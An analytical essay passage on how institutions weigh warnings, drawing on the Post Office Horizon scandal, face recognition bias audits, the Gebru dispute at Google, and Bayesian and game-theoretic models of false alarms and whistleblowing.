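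A court could force the Post Office and Fujitsu to hand over documents. About 555 claimants sued, and in 2019 the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, gave two judgments accepting their main arguments. The first rejected the Post Office's reading of the contract. For the second, he heard experts for both sides who had examined Fujitsu's internal error records. He found that faults had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office settled for £57 million, about 80% of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. Felstead received £17,000. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and ruled that the prosecutions had been an affront to its conscience, meaning they should never have taken place.

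In January 2024 the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* ran on four successive nights. The Blog of the APA's *Lies, Fiction, and the Post Office* (2024) describes "an extraordinary outpouring of public outrage". The drama contained no new evidence about the software, and the High Court had settled the main facts four years earlier, but the drama made it harder for ministers to do nothing. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds of the convictions without waiting for individual appeals. It had been almost as clear in 2019 that the sub-postmasters were right, so disbelief cannot explain the delay. The government had a high threshold for acting, which public anger lowered.

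*Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a slow and adversarial process for claiming redress. The Post Office is also opposing the first appeal over Capture, a floppy-disk program that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the program had been wrong. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that by June an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. A prosecutor may properly contest an appeal, and evidence about Horizon does not prove anything about different software. But when Beamish first raised Capture, the Post Office told him it held no information about it.

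### Lacey's reading of the case

*Horizon, Windrush and Grenfell tell us clearly* (Lacey, 2024) applies Fricker's ideas to the scandal. Lacey, a professor of law at the London School of Economics, argues that power affects whose claims to knowledge are accepted, and that the effect grows with the inequality between people. Many sub-postmasters were working class, and many belonged to ethnic minorities. In her view, the criminal justice system gave "epistemic preference" to an establishment organisation that relied on computer evidence. She sees the same pattern in the treatment of Grenfell Tower's residents, whose safety complaints went unheeded before the 2017 fire, and of overseas students whom the authorities falsely accused of cheating in English tests.

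Her claim about preference for the institution is well supported. Investigators asked Felstead to disprove a theft, but nobody made the Post Office prove that its software worked. As in the shaken baby trials that Lackey describes, believing one side too much wronged the other. This could have happened without any prejudice against sub-postmasters.

Fricker's central kind of testimonial injustice requires a prejudice about identity, and here the evidence is weaker. Sub-postmasters were often respected locally, and the Post Office disbelieved them whatever their background. Some evidence does point to racial prejudice. In 2023 a campaigner obtained guidance for Post Office investigators that sorted suspects into racial categories with offensive names, and the Post Office apologised for it. Race may explain why some sub-postmasters fared worse than others, but not why nearly all of them lost.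 To show that prejudice changed the outcome, one would compare sub-postmasters from different ethnic groups who had similar shortfalls, and see whether the Post Office prosecuted one group more often or accepted its explanations less often. Lacey does not offer such a comparison.

Williams's finding about what staff knew raises a different difficulty. An official who knows that Horizon produces false shortfalls, but tells a sub-postmaster that the system is sound, may believe the complaint entirely. The official is then being deceitful, and training in unbiased listening would not help. Lacey's account fits the neighbours, lawyers and courts better, because they had to decide whom to believe. Even in their case, unbiased listening is only part of the remedy. An unprejudiced juror could still have convicted Felstead, because the Post Office had not produced the records her expert had asked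 for.

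## Algorithmic bias research and warnings from outside a company

With the full Horizon records, Tracy Felstead's expert might have found a software fault in her own account. But someone harmed by a biased system can have every record of their own case and still find nothing that proves the bias. Software is biased, in the sense used here, when its mistakes fall more heavily on one group than on another. Proving it requires comparing error rates between groups, and one person's records don't contain those rates.

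At least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had followed a mistaken face match by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Woodruff could show that the match was wrong, but her case alone could not show that the software misidentifies Black women more often than other people, because it misidentifies some people in every group.

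Cameras at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Regulators compared its stores and found that false matches were more common in those serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and they barred the chain from using the technology in its stores for five years. A customer saw only one store and knew little about the others, just as a sub-postmaster knew little about other branches. Many customers would also have lacked a name for what was happening to them, a gap Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice.

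### From one face to 1,270

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, tried several companies' face software on herself. Some of it did not detect her face, and some labelled her male, according to the Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page.

A single wrong label is weak evidence that the software is biased. Suppose the software mislabels either 12% of all faces, regardless of group, or 35% of darker-skinned women's faces. A wrong label for one darker-skinned woman is 2.9 times as likely in the second case, which would raise a 1% prior probability of that case to 2.9%. Raising it to 95% would take results for a little over 40 darker-skinned women on average, chosen without knowing how the software had labelled them. Forty complaints would not be enough, because people complain when the software fails, and nobody would know how many women it had labelled correctly.

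For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and their members' skin tones were near the two ends of the range. A dermatologist graded each face on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers split the scale into a lighter and a darker half. Lighter-skinned faces made up 80% and 86% of two existing sets of test photographs. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the new set through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that predicts a person's sex from a photograph.

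| Share of faces given the wrong sex | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company that looked only at the bottom row of the table could think its product was ready to sell. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Random guessing would have misclassified about half of the faces.

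The African photographs were generally of poorer quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by looking only at the South African photographs, which were of good quality and covered a wide range of skin tones. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women in them, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

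They did not claim to know the cause. They suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites later work by Muthukumar, who concluded that skin type itself had very little effect on the software's decisions. If so, the companies needed a different repair from the obvious one, but the researchers were still right that the software was mislabeling the women.

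The companies could check the Gender Shades audit without trusting Buolamwini, then a graduate student. Anyone with an account could submit the same photographs, count the wrong answers and get the same results, whatever their opinion of the companies. Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm at the time, which made her less of an outsider than Buolamwini, but the figures did not depend on that either. In terms of Bayes' rule, the high likelihood ratio came from the method, so hearers no longer had to estimate one for the speaker.

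Some of that advantage has gone. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer supplies the photographs, because European privacy law now protects many of them. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that the League has instead released the original answers from the companies' systems, so sceptics can recheck the calculations but can't rerun the test. Calling a test an "audit" also adds less credibility than it might. The League itself describes algorithmic audits as "poorly defined". If a company picks the auditor, the test set and the results to publish, people learn little from hearing that an audit took place.

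### What naming the companies did

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the first audit with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to no more than about 17%. Amazon's error rate on the same group was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%.

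This is the best evidence that publicity changed the products, but it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The named companies also knew which photographs to expect and could have tuned their software to them. Publicity is still the likelier explanation, because three separate companies improved so quickly and Amazon, which had ample money and engineers, was so far behind them.

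### The vendors' objections

In January 2019 Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, disputed the second audit in a blog post, writing that the researchers had tested the wrong thing. Face analysis estimates traits such as sex or age from one photograph. Face identification, which the police use, compares photographs to determine whether they show the same person. Wood argued that error rates for analysis gave no basis for conclusions about identification.

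Wood was right that errors in gender classification did not imply errors in face recognition, and Buolamwini and Gebru had already written that somebody still needed to check. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) did so. Photographs that software had labelled with the wrong sex were, if anything, less likely to cause a false match, although people whose photographs it sometimes mislabelled were more likely to go unrecognised. But Wood's objection shows only that the audit had not tested the police product. He also cited an in-house test of identification that had produced no false matches at a strict setting, which was relevant evidence, though it came from the seller.

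His other main defence was the strict setting. Identification software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the customer decides how high the score must be to count as a match. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union had used Amazon's software, at its default setting of 80%, to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software had wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon replied that 80% was the wrong setting for such work, and later recommended 99% for the police.

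Thresholds matter as much as Amazon said. Computer Weekly describes a British test of NeoFace, another company's software, in which lower thresholds produced more false matches and a racial imbalance, with more Black people wrongly matched. But Amazon's defence works only if customers use the recommended setting, and a sheriff's office in Oregon that had bought its software told Gizmodo in 2019 that it used no threshold at all. Some buyers cannot set the threshold themselves. In the 2017 audit, Microsoft's and Face++'s software returned "male" or "female" without a score, because the companies had already picked the cut-off.

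Wood also complained that the researchers had used an old version. Anyone who can repeat the test can answer that objection by running it on the new version.

Other vendors objected that the gaps were large as ratios but small in absolute terms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* notes that only four of 116 algorithms tested on American arrest photographs wrongly matched more than 1% of pairs for any group. That is reassuring for a phone or a passport gate, which compares one face with one photograph, but a police search compares one face with millions. One algorithm in the same data wrongly matched 0.025% of pairs for Black men, and at that setting a search of 19 million photographs would return about 4,750 wrong faces. Police therefore need a far stricter setting, and the industry's figure is a poor guide to how the software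 behaves there. Amazon's own argument that results from one use do not carry over to another applies to this figure too.

### The US government's tests

The figures in that dispute came from a December 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. NIST found that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across sexes, ages and races. According to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties blog, the study covered 189 algorithms from 99 vendors and included 13 tests, 11 that checked whether two photographs showed the same person and two that searched a database. For people from East Africa, some algorithms produced up to 100 times as many false matches as the baseline.

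The NIST study had three strengths that two academics could not have supplied. It tested identification, which directly answered Wood's main objection. It covered most of the industry at once, although Amazon had not submitted its software. And NIST had no product to sell or campaign to run, and vendors already used its rankings in their advertising, which made it awkward for them to call NIST biased.

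NIST's findings only partly supported the critics. In its summary, NIST reported that some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups in false matches, and it told buyers to find out how their own algorithm behaved. Some vendors were therefore right to say that the criticism did not apply to them. This is a reason to trust NIST's other findings, because a body that reports results against both sides probably would not have reported a bias that was not there.

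The audits of 2018 and 2019 no longer describe what companies sell. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists how false matches and missed matches vary by age, sex and race for each algorithm that confirms identities. Software from the German company Cognitec did worst on West African women aged 65 and over, wrongly matching 1.9% of pairs in 2018 and 0.5% in 2024. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in NIST's latest test of searches among 12 million people, and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that gaps between demographic groups are also shrinking in software that estimates age. None of these figures can be compared directly with the 34.7% in *Gender Shades*, because a false match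 and a wrong sex are different mistakes, but errors are clearly falling.

### Gebru and Google

Buolamwini could publish her audits without any vendor's approval. By 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's team on the ethics of artificial intelligence, and she needed her employer's approval to publish her next warning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models that she wrote with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other colleagues, covered the energy that ever larger models use, the prejudices in training text too large to check, and the risk that readers mistake fluent output for understanding.

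In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google's employees off it. She asked who had objected and on what grounds, and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also emailed a group of women colleagues, criticising the company's record on diversity and urging them to stop doing diversity paperwork. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that sending the email was not how a manager should behave. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

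Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, though Google required two weeks, and that the reviewers had found it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google seldom enforced the two-week rule, and that internal reviewers normally checked for confidential material and left the quality of the research to the conference. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the way the departure had made people doubt their place at the company, but did not say that Google had been wrong about the paper. The conference accepted the paper, and the authors presented it in March 2021.

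People can reasonably disagree about whether Gebru resigned, because she had made a conditional offer to leave. Google's treatment of the paper is easier to judge. A company has a fair interest in what appears under its name, but missing references are a good reason to ask for more references and a poor reason to insist on withdrawal. Google's other option, removing its employees' names, would have left every claim and gap in place and removed only the evidence that people inside Google believed the claims.

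Control over publication also makes the published papers weaker evidence. That December, Reuters reported that Google had begun an extra review of papers on sensitive topics and had asked some authors to take a more positive tone. Suppose a company's researchers run ten studies, five of which find a problem, and the company publishes all the favourable ones and one of the others. Even if every published paper is accurate, outsiders would see one problem in six papers and estimate that 17% of studies find one, when the true figure is 50%.

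### What the British police knew

In December 2025 the British government published test results that confirmed bias in a facial recognition system the police were already using. Officers across the UK can use it to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The software returns a list of similar faces, which a trained operator and then an investigator review. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

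The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test by the laboratory, which is Britain's measurement institute. It photographed 401 actors and police cadets, hid pictures of them among 180,000 custody photographs, and used facial recognition software to search for them. When the person was there, the software ranked the right face first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the person was absent, the results depended on the match threshold. At 0.9, the software returned nobody. At 0.8, it wrongly returned someone in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

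The figure for the white group reflects one or two false matches at most, so the exact ratio between the groups is unreliable. The figure for Black women reflects dozens of false matches, although these came from only 60 women. Some differences remain at the higher threshold of 0.9, where the software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

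A false match harms a stranger whose old custody photograph resembles the suspect. That person will usually never learn that a search returned their photograph, so they cannot complain.

Officials had known of the bias for some time. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that the laboratory's first findings dated from March 2024 and that ministers heard of the bias that October. According to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which they knew greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and a month later the chiefs reversed the order.

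The forces' complaint deserves consideration, because many of the lost leads may have been correct. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of true matches, but those tests used good photographs. A blurred still from a shop camera will score lower even when the match is right. The police could have traced a few hundred of the lost leads to find out how many were correct, then compared the number of crimes solved with the number of strangers wrongly suspected. People who might have been wrongly suspected had no say, so the complaints came only from the forces that had lost leads.

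The Home Office says that two people check every match before anyone acts on it. This must prevent many errors, though the software has already selected the faces they check for resemblance to the suspect. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, said that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular meetings with the Home Office about this kind of risk.

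Better software was on sale throughout. Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that the database ran a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement without significant bias and would test it early in 2026. In November 2026 it said that forces could start using it in 2027.

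### What made institutions act

The three companies in the first audit changed their products after a test that anyone could repeat and a headline that named them. The fix needed only a new release, and it improved what they sold. Amazon had more at stake in 2019 because it was selling to the police, and it responded with a rebuttal when an audit named it. Dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter that April supporting the audit and asking Amazon to stop those sales. Amazon continued them after NIST's study came out in December.

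In June 2020, as protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer spread across the United States, three companies pulled back from facial recognition within days of each other. IBM gave up its general-purpose products, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, later extended, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law. Nobody had published a new measurement of the software's accuracy gaps that month. Independent confirmation probably still helped, since by then a company could hardly defend sales to police by denying that the gaps existed, but it had not been enough to end those sales in the previous six months.

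British officials had the laboratory's confirmation of bias for 21 months before it was published, and in that time they took one precaution, which lasted about a month. After publication, the regulator demanded answers and the government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. Police forces can respond to a test without a scandal. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused its live face-scanning cameras over possible bias before the regulator audited it. But live cameras were only one of Essex's tools, whereas every force had come to rely on the national database.

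On this evidence, a repeatable test with a named target is enough to get a fault fixed when the fix is easy. Independent confirmation makes a warning hard to deny, which greatly helps the next person who raises it. When acting would mean giving up something the institution values, such as police contracts or leads, it has tended to wait until someone with power over it, or a large enough public, put pressure on it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a law that would require independent tests for bias and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. Under such a law, the police chiefs who lowered the threshold again in 2024 would have had to justify the decision to someone other than the forces that wanted it.

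## Judging warners by motive, track record and agreement

Anyone could repeat the Gender Shades audit, so nobody had to decide how far to trust Joy Buolamwini. Few warnings can be tested that way. An engineer may be uneasy about a part that nobody has tried in the cold, or a researcher may fear what a future AI system will do. An official who must decide soon can then only look for signs of whether the person giving the warning is credible.

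In *Experts* (2001), Goldman considered the related problem of how a novice should choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice can look at how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials they hold, whether they have a stake in the answer and how often they have been right before. Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) gives a similar list for citizens, who should ask whether a scientist has the relevant expertise, is honest, responds properly to criticism and belongs to a consensus of trustworthy experts. Anderson thinks this is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web, and uses global warming as the test case.

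Officials are better placed than Goldman's novice because they can often pay to have a warning checked. They don't need to work out which expert is right, and a fairly weak sign can be enough to justify checking it.

### Credentials and skill in argument

Anderson ranks people by expertise. From lowest to highest, the ranks are laypeople, people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, researchers active in the field, and those whose work the rest of the field builds on. Roger Boisjoly would have ranked near the top on rubber seals. Buolamwini was right about vendors' face analysis products, but as a graduate student at the time, she would have ranked below the vendors' senior scientists.

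Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is sceptical of ranking opinions by expertise, citing evidence that experts judging under uncertainty do little better than novices or chance. That can't be true of every field, since astronomers predict eclipses far better than novices do. Credentials are probably most informative in fields where experts regularly find out whether they were right, and warnings about new technologies often fall outside those fields.

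Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from watching experts argue, even without understanding the technical claims. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns against relying on quick, polished answers, which coached witnesses also give. Anderson likewise gives less credibility to anyone who keeps repeating a claim after others have rebutted it.

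Trusting whichever side had more data would have favoured the wrong side on the night before the Challenger launch, because Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching, could not quantify his concern. People who defend a product with a long record have more data to cite than people who fear conditions that nobody has tested.

Anderson also expects responsible experts to share their data and submit to peer review. An employee who warns about a confidential product can do neither without the employer's consent. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. That is sensible for someone forming an opinion about climate science, but an official who has to respond to a warning can't follow it, because delaying a decision has the same effect, for the time being, as rejecting the warning.

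### When agreement adds nothing

Ten experts who agree seem more convincing than one. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when they are. Suppose X and Y both believe that a hazard is real. The likelihood ratio for the pair is a product:

ratio for X and Y together = ratio for X × (chance that Y agrees with X if the hazard is real ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is not)

The weight of Y's agreement with X is a fraction: the chance that Y agrees when X is right, divided by the chance that Y agrees when X is wrong. If Y simply copies X, the fraction is 1 and the agreement adds nothing, as with a sub-postmaster who complains only because he has read about someone else's complaint. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. If Y would agree 80% of the time when X is right and only 40% when X is wrong, the fraction is 2, and Y's agreement raises a warning's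 ratio from 20 to 40.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how experts influence one another may assume their views are independent, and so may go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field often learn from the same teachers and leading figures. A few experts who each checked a claim themselves can deserve more weight than a larger group who did not.

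An American flu scare shows how a unanimous vote can mislead. In January 1976 a new strain of flu made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe the theories that made a pandemic seem likely, including that major epidemics came every eleven years and that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy. President Ford met the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. If most of them relied on those theories, their agreement was little more evidence than one expert's opinion. Experiments that did not depend on the theories suggested a pandemic was less likely. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms.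 The flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter.

According to Goldman, a second expert's opinion is valuable only if the expert reached it in a way that could have exposed the first expert's mistake, such as by running a separate experiment or seriously trying to refute the first expert's reasons. An official can ask each person who supports or dismisses a warning what they looked at themselves.

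### Motive and willingness to pay a price

A 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Goldman cites it as evidence that interests matter. If bias explained the whole gap, and 38% of the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion, the company-funded analyses would have reached favourable conclusions about 33 of every 38 bad drugs. A favourable company-funded analysis would be 87% as likely for a bad drug as for a good one, so readers would learn almost nothing from it. An unfavourable one would be strong evidence because it went against the funder's interests. But bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may mainly fund analyses of drugs they expect to do well.

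The motives of people who offer reassurance should be questioned too, not just those of people who complain, as is usual. Investigators reasonably suspected sub-postmasters of blaming Horizon to escape a debt, but the Post Office had far more money at stake in the claim that Horizon worked. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, were urging their own company to disappoint its customer.

A bad motive also weakens a warning less than many listeners think. If the warner in the earlier example had a grudge that made false alarms five times as common, the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 4, which is still high enough to justify a check.

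Some hearers look for the opposite sign, that a warner has made a sacrifice to speak. Tracy Felstead made one when she refused to apologise for a theft she denied. Several researchers have given up well-paid jobs at AI companies to warn about them. Sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because someone who was pretending would usually give up first. It is much weaker evidence that the warner is right, since sincere people can be mistaken.

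An institution that believes only warners who suffer for speaking up will also hear fewer warnings. Suppose half of false alarms are honest mistakes and half are attempts to gain something. Suppose also that retaliation silences everyone hoping to gain, along with half of the honest warners, whether right or mistaken.

| Per 10,000 cases, 100 with a real hazard | Speaking is cheap | Speaking is expensive |
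|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 40 | 20 |
| False warnings | 198 | about 50 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 40 |
| Loss averted by checking them all | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the checks | 238 | about 70 |
| Net gain | 1,762 | about 930 |

Each warning is twice as informative when speaking up requires a large personal sacrifice, yet the institution gains only about half as much overall. It is fair to give extra weight to someone who has made that sacrifice, but it is a mistake to treat people who haven't as less serious, or to keep the sacrifice large because it filters out nuisance complaints.

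### Counting false alarms

Officials who doubt warnings often point to past scares that came to nothing. Hansen and Tickner tried to count them for the European Environment Agency's report *Late lessons from early warnings*, building on a study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) in *Risk Analysis*. They searched for cases that somebody had called over-regulation or a false alarm, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation. They classed a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists had since become at least 67% confident that the risk wasn't there.

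| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Somebody raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 |
| The critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 |
| Genuine false positive | 4 |

The four false positives were the 1976 flu vaccinations, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' long reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because officials expected a crop disease to devastate the harvest again. Hansen and Tickner conclude from these figures that false positives are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

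Hansen and Tickner's count is useful against the critics whose examples it re-examined, but it can't show how often warnings are false, because they started from cases that critics had complained about rather than from a list of warnings or even regulations. Their four false alarms also can't be compared with the missed warnings in the first volume of *Late lessons*, because its editors chose those cases as examples of missed warnings.

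The definition also keeps the number of false positives low, because scientists rarely become confident that something is harmless. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, for example, had put only one substance in its category for probably not causing cancer. If half of the 32 disputed cases eventually proved harmless, 20 of the 64 cases in which the question was whether the risk existed would be false positives, or 31%.

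Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and Tickner's study classified risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some of the cases differently. Another difficulty is that their category of alarms without regulation includes the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. No regulator withdrew the vaccine, but many British parents stopped using it, and anyone asking how often warners are right would count the claim as a false alarm.

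According to a review in *Resources* of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. With decades of hindsight, he judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true. One exception to the pattern was Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* as a journalist and did not work at a research institution.

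An institution should expect a higher rate of false warnings than Mazur's 13 in 31, because Mazur's cases were already prominent enough to become national controversies. Checking every warning was still worthwhile in the worked example, where the rate was much higher, at 83%.

The flu vaccinations show that a false alarm can cause harm and expense. Officials stopped the programme after vaccinating 40 million people because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was more common among those vaccinated. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. Vaccination, lawsuits and compensation cost roughly $224 million. But the 1968 pandemic had cost about $3.9 billion, so in money alone the programme was worthwhile if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 6% and the vaccine would have prevented most of the loss. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate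 was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight.

### Whether people stop listening

A false alarm may also do harm later if it leads people to ignore the next warning. Research on tornado warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, found that the actual share of false warnings in a county predicted neither what people believed that share to be nor whether they took shelter.

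The survey relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and the casualty figures could partly reflect other differences between places. An experiment avoids both problems. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Volunteers followed the advice less when false alarms were much more common, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. When volunteers were also told the probability of frost, they followed the advice more and made better decisions.

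Repeated false alarms therefore probably do reduce response, though less predictably than in the fable. The experiment also suggests that warners can easily limit this effect by stating the odds. A warner who says "about one chance in six" is not discredited when the hazard fails to appear, and listeners who know the figure have less reason to feel deceived.

### Why reacting to every report can silence people

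In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Chassang and Padró i Miquel model a situation where the person whom a warning concerns can punish the warner, and the authority has no proof beyond the warner's word. They show that the obvious policy of investigating whenever somebody reports, and never otherwise, can end all reporting.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A manager gains 10 from breaking a safety rule. If inspectors come, the manager is caught and loses 20. An employee knows about the breach and would like to report it. The manager can see whether inspectors come but not whether the employee reported, so the manager can threaten to punish the employee if inspectors arrive. The manager would lose 40 by carrying out the punishment. The threat is credible and severe enough to keep the employee quiet.

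Suppose inspectors come after every report and at no other time. The manager makes the threat and the employee stays silent, so no inspectors come. The manager keeps the 10 without having to carry out the punishment, and so loses nothing by making the threat. The authority sees no reports and may think nothing is wrong.

Now suppose inspectors sometimes come without a report. The manager can't tell whether the employee spoke, so the threat works only if the manager punishes the employee after every inspection. Silencing the employee now reduces the manager's gain from breaking the rule. The table gives the average gain, where obeying the rule gives 0.

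| Chance of inspection after a report / without one | Breaks the rule and threatens | Breaks the rule and doesn't threaten | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 10 | −10 | Breach and silence |
| 25% / 10% | 4 | 5 | Breach, but the employee reports |
| 75% / 30% | −8 | −5 | No breach |

In the middle row, for example, a manager who threatens faces a 10% chance of losing 60 (20 for being caught and 40 for the punishment), which leaves 10 − 6 = 4. Without the threat, the employee reports and the manager faces a 25% chance of losing 20, which leaves 10 − 5 = 5, so the manager does better by not threatening.

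The employee's protection depends on the ratio between the two chances of inspection. It is 2.5 to 1 in both of the lower rows, low enough that an inspection gives the manager little idea whether anyone reported. Tripling both chances keeps the ratio the same and makes the breach unprofitable. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's earlier working paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), similarly recommends getting people to complain first and then scaling up enforcement without making an intervention more revealing.

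The result holds only if the manager doesn't learn about reports in some other way. In a team of three, or where only one engineer could have known about the fault, a few random inspections won't do much to hide a report. They also cost money where nothing is wrong. But a company that inspects only in response to complaints, and takes the absence of complaints as good news, has chosen the policy in the top row of the table.

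### How protection can make reports less persuasive

The other way to deal with retaliation is to forbid it. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, modelled such a law and tested it in a laboratory experiment. Protection makes it safer for an employee to report real misconduct. But it may also protect an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work, which gives that employee a reason to invent misconduct. A prosecutor can't tell a true report from an invented one without investigating.

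Again with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 100 firms are breaking the law.

| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the 20 guilty firms | 5 | 15 |
| Reports from the 80 innocent firms | 1 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio of a report | 20 | 3 |
| Chance that a report is true | 83% | 43% |

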